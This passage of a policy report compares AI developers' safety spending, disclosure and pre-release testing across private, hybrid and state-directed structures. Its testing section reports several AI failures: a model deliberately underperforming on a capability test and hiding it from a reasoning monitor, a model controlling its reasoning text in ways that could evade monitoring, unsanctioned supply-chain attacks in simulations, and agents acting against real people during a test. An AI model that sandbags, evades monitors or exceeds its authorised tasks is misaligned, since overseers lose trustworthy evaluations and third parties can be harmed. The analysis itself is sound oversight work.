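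The filing does help show whether Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to limit its safety work. Shortages of chips and skilled staff, and the fear of falling behind, are more plausible limits.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This legally allows them to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but doesn't set a minimum. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing. Companies write such documents to attract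 investors and avoid lawsuits, so the filing's tone is weak evidence about the company's safety budget.

OpenAI's main figure measures something different, the computing cost of monitoring models as they work. In August 2026 the company said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin reported. The 2023 promise was also 20%, but it was for alignment research. Monitoring's share of total computing is also lower than 20%. If a task needs 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses 20 of 120 units, or about 17%. If OpenAI monitored only half of its computing in this way, the share would fall to about 9%. These figures don't show that OpenAI devotes two or three times as much computing power to safety as Anthropic.

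The only recent staff number comes from Z.ai, which told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had ten or more people in product safety. Google DeepMind's published survey answers don't list a safety team. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI didn't answer the survey, but a company with a large safety team would have had good reason to mention it. Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either, but the Institute credits it with safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and the wider company's security team.

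Safety spending figures for the state-directed developers don't appear to be public. Governments announce total budgets for AI projects, as they did for the new European research initiative, but without a breakdown, readers can't tell how much of the total goes to safety.

### Money from governments and donors

A developer's accounts can also miss safety work that others pay for. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British governments' AI testing bodies had evaluated its models. Taxpayers pay the testers' salaries, while OpenAI bears the smaller cost of giving them access and support.

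Governments have spent modest amounts on such bodies by the industry's standards. The British government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, before turning it into the AI Safety Institute. Not all of that money was for safety, because the taskforce also had to help Britain build and adopt AI. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for an American institute. For comparison, Epoch AI cites "optimistic" projections that Anthropic would earn $4.5 billion in 2025 and lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. This implies costs of about $9.7 billion, so Britain's initial funding was little more than 1% of Anthropic's projected costs for that year.

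Donors pay for some of the testing too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to models. If Anthropic had paid a consultant for an equally thorough study, the fee would have appeared in its costs. The arrangement protects METR's independence, but it also means that Anthropic's safety spending understates the effort that went into checking its systems.

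Safety spending by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, is harder to estimate. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, safety standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. It hasn't said how much of either sum will go to safety, so counting the whole $25 billion would be misleading. OpenAI itself has a $2 million programme for outside research on AI and mental health.

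Outside money can add to a developer's effort or replace it, depending on how the developer responds. If a government spends $5 million on tests and the developer cuts its own testing by $5 million, the public has paid for work that would have happened anyway. If the government's testers look for dangers that the developer ignored, total effort rises by at least the full $5 million. None of the published figures distinguishes these cases. That gap matters most for developers with close government ties, because officials are most likely to be doing part of their work.

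### Whether the figures support a ranking

The published figures can't be used to rank state-directed champions, competitive private developers and public-private hybrids by how much they spend on safety. The only developers with a recent figure of their own, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, are all hybrids, so there are no such figures for the other two types. The three figures also can't be compared with each other, because one is a share of R&D computing, one is an addition to computing costs and one is a number of people.

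OpenAI neglected its superalignment team when it was a competitive private company and introduced new monitoring when it was a hybrid, but government ties may not explain the change. The monitoring followed a serious security incident, and OpenAI's models had become far more capable in the meantime. Either could be enough to explain the change.

A fair comparison would need a full year of safety spending from several developers of each type, under one definition of safety, plus what governments and donors spent on testing those developers' models. If this outside spending were left out, a state laboratory whose ministry ran all its safety tests could appear to spend nothing on safety, even if its models were tested more than those of a private company that paid for its own tests.

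## Comparing what developers disclose

Developers publish much more about their safety practices than about their safety budgets, so disclosure allows a wider comparison than spending does.

### A checklist for one release

Six items cover most of what a developer can disclose about the safety of a model:

1. **Safety framework.** Does it say at what capability level the developer would act, and who would decide?
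2. **System card.** Did it come out with the model, and does it describe the version that customers use?
3. **Dangerous-capability results.** Does the developer give results and explain how hard its testers tried to bring out the capability?
4. **Incident reports.** Does the developer report failures that outsiders hadn't noticed?
5. **Outside reviews.** What could the reviewers see, who paid them, and could the developer veto or redact their findings?
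6. **Whistleblowing policy.** Can the public read the rules that protect employees who report safety problems?

The table applies the checklist to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), DeepSeek's V4 (spring 2026) and Intern-S1-Pro, a large scientific model that the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released in February 2026.

| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Intern-S1-Pro |
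|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | None published | Published in 2025 |
| System card | Published | Technical report, mainly on design and performance | Technical report, mainly on design and performance |
| Dangerous-capability results | Published | Little or nothing | Separate report on several developers' models |
| Incident reports | Company has reported intrusions by Claude models | None known | None known |
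| Outside reviews | METR tested it before release | None known before release | None known before release |
| Whistleblowing policy | Published | None published | None known |

Anthropic does best in this comparison, but a result marked "published" can still be vague. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up in AI research at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR put it at roughly two times. The system card may have been correct, but "at least 1.5" tells readers little about how large the speed-up was.

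DeepSeek and the Shanghai laboratory both publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run their own tests without asking permission. Anthropic doesn't allow testing without permission. But outsiders can run these tests only after release, and can't learn from them what happened at the developer during training.

The two Chinese developers work under the same national laws, so nationality doesn't explain why only the laboratory has a framework. One possible reason is that the laboratory mainly produces research and has few customers whom disclosures might alarm. Its first report on dangerous capabilities, from July 2025, covered risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, but predates Intern-S1-Pro. G42, the state-directed company in Abu Dhabi, is also on METR's list of developers with published safety policies, so state direction doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure.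 Private ownership doesn't guarantee it either, since Mistral, a private company, has published no framework.

### The Index's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on information sharing. The table lists those grades alongside four kinds of document the Institute looked for. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. Another is the behaviour specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to act.

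| Company | Information-sharing grade | System prompts | Behaviour specification | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Meta | D+ | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| xAI | D | Some | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No | No | No |
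| DeepSeek | D- | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | D- | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns belong to other parts of the Index and don't count towards the information-sharing grade. "Partly" means a company described its policy in the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

Google DeepMind publishes neither of the technical documents but has the same grade as OpenAI, which publishes one. This is possible because only two of the ten indicators concern technical documents. Five record whether a company took part in voluntary schemes, including a G7 reporting process and the European Union's (EU) code of practice. Another covers engagement with safety legislation, on which reviewers criticised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grade therefore combines openness about models with willingness to join international schemes. Western governments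 or groups organise most of these schemes, so a Chinese company could publish excellent test results and still score poorly on half of the indicators.

Which industrial structure has the higher grades also depends on when we classify the companies. On the usual American scale, a B+ is worth 3.3 points, a B- 2.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7. Under the December 2026 classification, the five hybrids average 1.74 and the four competitive private companies 1.43, so hybrids seem slightly more open. But the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the US government restricted any releases by OpenAI or Anthropic. If those two count as competitive private companies, that group's average rises to 1.95 and the remaining hybrids' average falls to 0.9.

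Those remaining hybrids are the three Chinese companies, so the second comparison can't separate the effect of structure from that of country. Country doesn't fully explain the grades either, since American companies' grades range from B+ to D and Mistral, a European company, shares the lowest grade with DeepSeek.

### Why competitors might disclose more

Competition can encourage disclosure if customers assume the worst about companies that stay silent. Suppose five developers have safety practices worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points to customers, who can't observe them directly. If no developer discloses, customers value each one at the average, which is 50. The best developer therefore gains 40 points by disclosing. The remaining four then average 40, so the next best gains 30 points by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer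 is left, and it gains nothing by disclosing.

Fewer developers disclose if disclosure harms their business. Suppose that each developer loses 25 points by publishing because rivals learn something from it. The two best developers still disclose. The third would gain 20 points and lose 25, so it stays silent, and so do the two below it. The Index shows a similar divide between three fairly open companies and six others, but we can't infer that the less open companies have worse practices. They may lose more by disclosing, or their customers may not ask for the information.

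Businesses are the customers most likely to ask how a model fails. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model needs to know this, and its lawyers may want the answer in writing. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has the highest grade. But Mistral, which sells to businesses and public bodies, has one of the lowest, so having business customers isn't enough to produce a high grade.

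Disclosure may also help developers recruit. Skilled safety researchers are scarce, and those who can choose between employers may prefer one whose research they can read and where they can publish their own. The 2024 departures from OpenAI show that some researchers will leave over safety, but not that publishing more would have kept them. Public trust gives developers another reason to disclose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some safety information would help criminals or is commercially sensitive.

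No published study appears to measure whether adding competitors makes AI developers disclose more. The argument that it does rests on theory and on evidence from a few companies that differ in many other ways. The evidence that competition can reduce disclosure is more direct.

### What Anthropic redacted

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times would not have surprised the team.

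Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

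Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it fits the race models. In Gan's model, the contest between labs would disappear if every lab published its capability findings at once, but a lab that did so alone would give up its lead and gain nothing in return. Redacting could also be safer, since helping rivals move faster could increase the danger. But a company that wanted to hide alarming evidence could give the same reason. METR limited this risk by keeping the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

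Competition does less to explain the wording of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true one could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty mattered for safety, and publishing it would have told rivals very little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

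Several earlier reviews involved less secrecy. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions it noted, it found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

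The subject probably explains much of the difference. Evidence about whether a model might sabotage its developer is less useful to a rival than evidence about how to do research twice as fast. The October review was also lighter and drew only on the company's internal report, so it contained less that was worth hiding. If this explanation is right, competition will make developers most secretive about the speed of AI research, which is also what outsiders would need to know to judge whether a race is getting out of control.

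However, redactions are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that gives outside evaluators no access will have no reviews to redact.

### Telling a regulator instead of the public

Public documents do not include the algorithm filings and security assessments that Chinese law requires. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must also keep records of the sources of their training data. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A technical standard sets out how to do the assessments. It is formally voluntary, but companies generally follow it because regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules.

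But the Institute also reports that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. The private filings therefore probably contain more about training data, labelling and forbidden content than about biological weapons or loss of control. Taking these filings into account should improve our view of how Chinese companies handle everyday harms more than our view of how they handle catastrophic ones. The companies' 2025 reports on their voluntary commitments offer some public evidence of how they handle catastrophic harms.

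American hybrids now create a similar problem, because closer government ties could lower a company's disclosure grade even as its safety work grows. The US government assessed GPT-5.6 before its public launch, and the White House has kept its testing framework private. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and publishes eight of the results. A year later it runs fifteen, but ten are for a government that wants the results kept confidential. A public index would show a fall from eight results to five, although the developer had increased its testing by half.

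The advantages of private disclosure are that a regulator can demand documents a company would never publish and can punish the company for lying. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR assessment, which would let legislators see the evidence without necessarily giving it to Anthropic's rivals. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would help states with small offices. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

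Other researchers can't find mistakes in confidential evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this matters especially for AI because the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants broadly agree on how books should look. Evaluators have no settled method for finding out whether a model would try to escape human control, so an outside expert's approval means less when nobody else can examine the reasons for it.

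### What the law requires

Some disclosure is no longer voluntary. The table gives the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| | European Union (AI Act) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California |
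| Must publish | A summary of training data | A transparency report for each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Transparency reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| Must tell the regulator | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
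| Status | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Mistral signed the code, so it may have given officials documents that the Index couldn't count. If so, the Index's bias against Chinese companies also affects a European one.

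California's law goes further on public disclosure and also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. New York, which is still setting up its system, opened registration on 10 November and requires large developers to register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

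New York's incident reports will be exempt from its public records law, so a developer could report a serious failure and the public might never hear of it. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow in places. Bot Mutiny notes that loss of control counts when it causes death or bodily injury, as does the theft of model weights. Intrusions that hurt nobody, like the ones Anthropic disclosed, may not qualify, so the public will depend on developers to disclose them voluntarily.

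The two state laws also favor some industrial structures over others, perhaps by accident. Their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a publicly funded laboratory with no sales could avoid them however capable its model was. Both laws decide which models to cover by the number of operations used in training rather than by capability, so they leave out a developer that builds a powerful model with few enough operations.

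As these laws take effect, a published framework will be weaker evidence of a developer's willingness to disclose. The Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five are American, so regulation may explain some of the openness that looks like a result of private competition. Outside review remains a better test of willingness for now, because neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will require independent audits under SB 315, which starts in 2027.

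## Comparing how models are tested before release

Even an independent auditor learns little from a weak test. Testing can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, because more skilled or patient testers might succeed where others failed.

### What makes a test informative

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) expresses this problem as a formula. It places danger on a single scale, where a model's true level is *y* and the level that should worry its developer is *y*\*. Test sensitivity, *r*, is the rate at which testers detect ability at each level. If *r* is constant between *y*\* and *y*, the chance of noticing that the model has passed *y*\* is 1 − e^(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)).

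With a test sensitivity of *r* = 1, testers have a 63% chance of noticing a model that is one unit past the threshold and an 86% chance if it is two units past. Doubling the sensitivity would give them an 86% chance at one unit past, when the model is less dangerous. If testers have no tests for levels above the threshold, *r* is zero there and they will never notice, however many easier tests they run. A single scale is a simplification. A model can be good at hacking and poor at biology, so a developer needs sensitive tests for each risk.

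A test's sensitivity depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear. The length of the test also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, with up to 64 AI sub-agents, tried to break into a widely used browser. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections and another 12 hours to break into the official one, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure.

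A model may also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. It caught nearly all of them when GPT-5.6 Sol did the same. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted, but it makes a low score on such a test harder to trust. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got full marks on one hacking benchmark, possibly because it had memorized published vulnerabilities.

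Even a sensitive test may achieve little if the wrong people run it or receive the result. Testers who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to soften their findings, and an alarming result protects the public only if someone who receives it is able and willing to delay the release.

### The Index's grades for risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute graded testing in the Risk Assessment part of its Summer 2026 Index. The table adds each company's type under the December 2026 classification.

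| Grade | Companies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI | Hybrid |
| C+ | Google DeepMind | Competitive private |
| D+ | Meta | Competitive private |
| D- | xAI | Competitive private |
| F | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Hybrid |
| F | Mistral | Competitive private |

Grades for both types range from C+ to F, so they don't support a simple ranking of structures. The Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead of the other two leaders because OpenAI tests for more risks and uses a wider variety of outside testers. It praises Anthropic for trying hard to draw out its models' abilities in autonomous research and in scheming (secretly working against their developers' intentions). xAI published no data on whether its models could do AI research.

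Three of the six indicators behind each grade cover a company's own work: its tests for dangerous capabilities, its elicitation, and its controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm. The other three cover outside reviews of those tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults. None of the six measures how long testers had. They also don't measure whether a bad result could stop a release, so a company could earn a good testing grade and still ignore the results. The Institute partly covers this gap under safety frameworks, where it found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

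### Testing by companies and the firms they hire

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through unusually extensive private testing before releasing it on 3 September 2026. On 7 August, after running its own tests, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is critical if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after this statement OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

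OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before broad internal use. Previously, its staff had used models widely before outside testers finished. A company can slow down despite competition, but OpenAI made these changes after the Hugging Face incident and while the government was taking a close interest in its models, so private incentives may not fully explain them.

In hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's result was the more alarming one, though we might expect the opposite from a company testing its own product. The difference may be that OpenAI gave the model more time and computing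 power. A high cyber risk rating can also advertise a model's capability, so reporting one doesn't always hurt the company.

SecureBio, a non-profit, tested Astra for biological risks. It had access to a version without the usual refusals, which lets testers measure the model's underlying ability. It also found that the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

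Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The firms had worked with OpenAI on several earlier releases. Long relationships help testers learn where to look, but they also give firms a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. OpenAI's own automated search found some jailbreaks, which the company says it addressed. One part of that search used the equivalent of 1,000 A100 chips (an older Nvidia model) running for more than eight days.

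None of these outsiders could stop the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute was also unsure whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Competition gives those leaders a reason to keep tests short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people testing OpenAI's models had been given days for work that had previously taken months. Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause two problems: developers may never build enough testing capacity, or they may fail to act on good evidence. The Astra tests are better evidence against the first problem than the second, because OpenAI released the model anyway. The release may have been right,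 since OpenAI had added safeguards, but outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own judgement.

### The American review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

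- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. But the order sets no minimum, so a one-day review would comply. The order also covers far less than OpenAI's own tests. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

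Rivalry also affected the length of this review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Newsday (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. A government can therefore face the same pressure to hurry as a company, with another country as the rival.

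The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that tests AI for the US government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose director has only a consulting role under the order. In 2024, under its former name, CAISI worked with AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Government testing of private models therefore began before the 2026 turn towards hybrids, and at first it produced public results.

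The new framework is less open. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before the White House briefed them. OpenAI put Astra through the review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "productive process" on 2 September. He said this in an interview with the commerce secretary, one of the officials whom the order requires agencies to consult, so his praise is weak evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI began a phased release the next day, initially limited to businesses. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what officials tested, what result would have worried them, or whether the phased release was their idea.

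The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so a bad test result can't formally stop a release. However, the recent suspension of Claude Fable 5 gave companies a reason to listen to officials.

### British government testing

AISI has no legal power to block a model either, but it publishes much more. It tested Astra before release to see whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, and found capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. For example, Astra followed instructions restricting what it wrote in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors in practice.

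On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. OpenAI had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. The two findings come from different tests, so both could be correct. Buyers had only OpenAI's more favourable account when Astra went on sale.

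Its next major test was harder. *Zero Energy* is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing, with no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute says that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

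| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore show what the models can do in favourable conditions, and don't predict how often criminals would succeed with the public versions. They still support OpenAI's "critical" rating, and they come from a body that OpenAI doesn't pay.

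AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. By then the original Astra had been on the market for almost three months. OpenAI could have acted on the GPT-6.2 result before launch, but the public could not have used it to argue for a delay. The test also shows that a good evaluation can quickly go out of date, since AISI's chief executive had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

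### Chinese registration and state-backed testing

In China, the state directs testing before release, even for companies it does not direct, and a regulator can block a service before the public uses it. If OpenAI wanted to offer Astra to the Chinese public, it would first have to run its own assessment of the model, then send its report and test questions to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can prompt the model themselves before deciding whether to register it.

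The technical standard behind these assessments lists 31 risks, including threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The 2024 version required at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

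These pass marks suit common, fairly minor harms, but not rare disasters. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting one. OpenAI's tests against repeated attacks are stricter because the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. Registration also neglects frontier risks, so Astra could fail because of its answers about Chinese politics while its most dangerous abilities went unmeasured.

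Other state-backed bodies do test for such abilities. In its July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory covered seven areas, including deception, uncontrolled AI research, weapons and hacking. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and placed none in red. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the Index reviewer Yi Zeng, also works on frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks.

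But no published Chinese rule makes a good result on these frontier tests a condition of registration. The people who test for the worst dangers can't stop a release. That power lies with the registration authorities, who mostly test for other things. The Shanghai laboratory also develops its own models, so it has a conflict of interest when it grades them or their rivals.

Foreign governments do some of the missing testing after release. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the weights of both models were already public, so no tester could get them withdrawn.

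### Who sees the results and who can act

The table follows Astra through all these tests. The last row is hypothetical.

| Test of Astra | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI, with a public summary | OpenAI's leaders |
| Irregular, SecureBio and four other firms | The testers and OpenAI, with a public summary | OpenAI's leaders |
| AISI's tests | AISI and OpenAI, with much of the detail made public | OpenAI's leaders; the British government can warn possible victims |
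| The American review | US officials, who may share results with OpenAI | Formally OpenAI's leaders, under possible government pressure |
| Chinese registration | OpenAI and Chinese regulators | Regulators, who can refuse to register the service |

AISI provides the best evidence that government involvement improves testing. It has reported weaknesses that a company played down or missed in its own account, and it can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy. The agency responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences, so a government test can be useful even when it doesn't delay a release. But AISI still depends on companies for early access, and it ran out of time in its Astra tests, as hired testers sometimes do.

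Government testers also make mistakes. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. Adding testers therefore adds some risk unless they can contain the models they study.

It is much harder to credit the American review with any improvement. The White House has kept both the test questions and the rules secret. Secrecy is reasonable for the questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and criminals could learn which attacks work. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage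 smaller laboratories and could let the largest companies shape the rules in their own favour. If that happened, the safety review would reduce the number of competitors, making its effect on safety even harder to predict.

Political misuse is a separate danger. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that the order gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic. The government suspended Fable 5 less than two weeks later, though under export controls rather than this order. The lack of a published standard made a political motive hard to rule out, but the suspension doesn't prove one. The missing standard could also discourage honest testing, since a developer in dispute with the government may hesitate to show officials its most alarming results.

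The coalition accepts that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework. They could keep the test questions secret while publishing which risks they test for, what result triggers a restriction and who makes the decision. A company could then check whether officials had treated it the same as its rivals, and researchers could compare the government's threshold with the developers' own.

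## Judging the safety pledges of private developers

A published threshold does little good unless the developer acts when a model crosses it. Developers make safety pledges to settle their response before a commercial deadline makes stopping expensive. To judge a pledge, it helps to ask what triggers it, what the developer must then do, who decides that a model has reached the trigger, who outside the company can check, and what releases the developer from the pledge.

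A company that promises to pause if a model becomes "too dangerous" gives up almost nothing if its executives decide what that means, nobody else sees the tests, and the company can rewrite the promise overnight. A stronger pledge would commit the company to stop training when a model reached a named test result, let an outside auditor run the test, and delay any change to the pledge for six months.

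### The Seoul commitments

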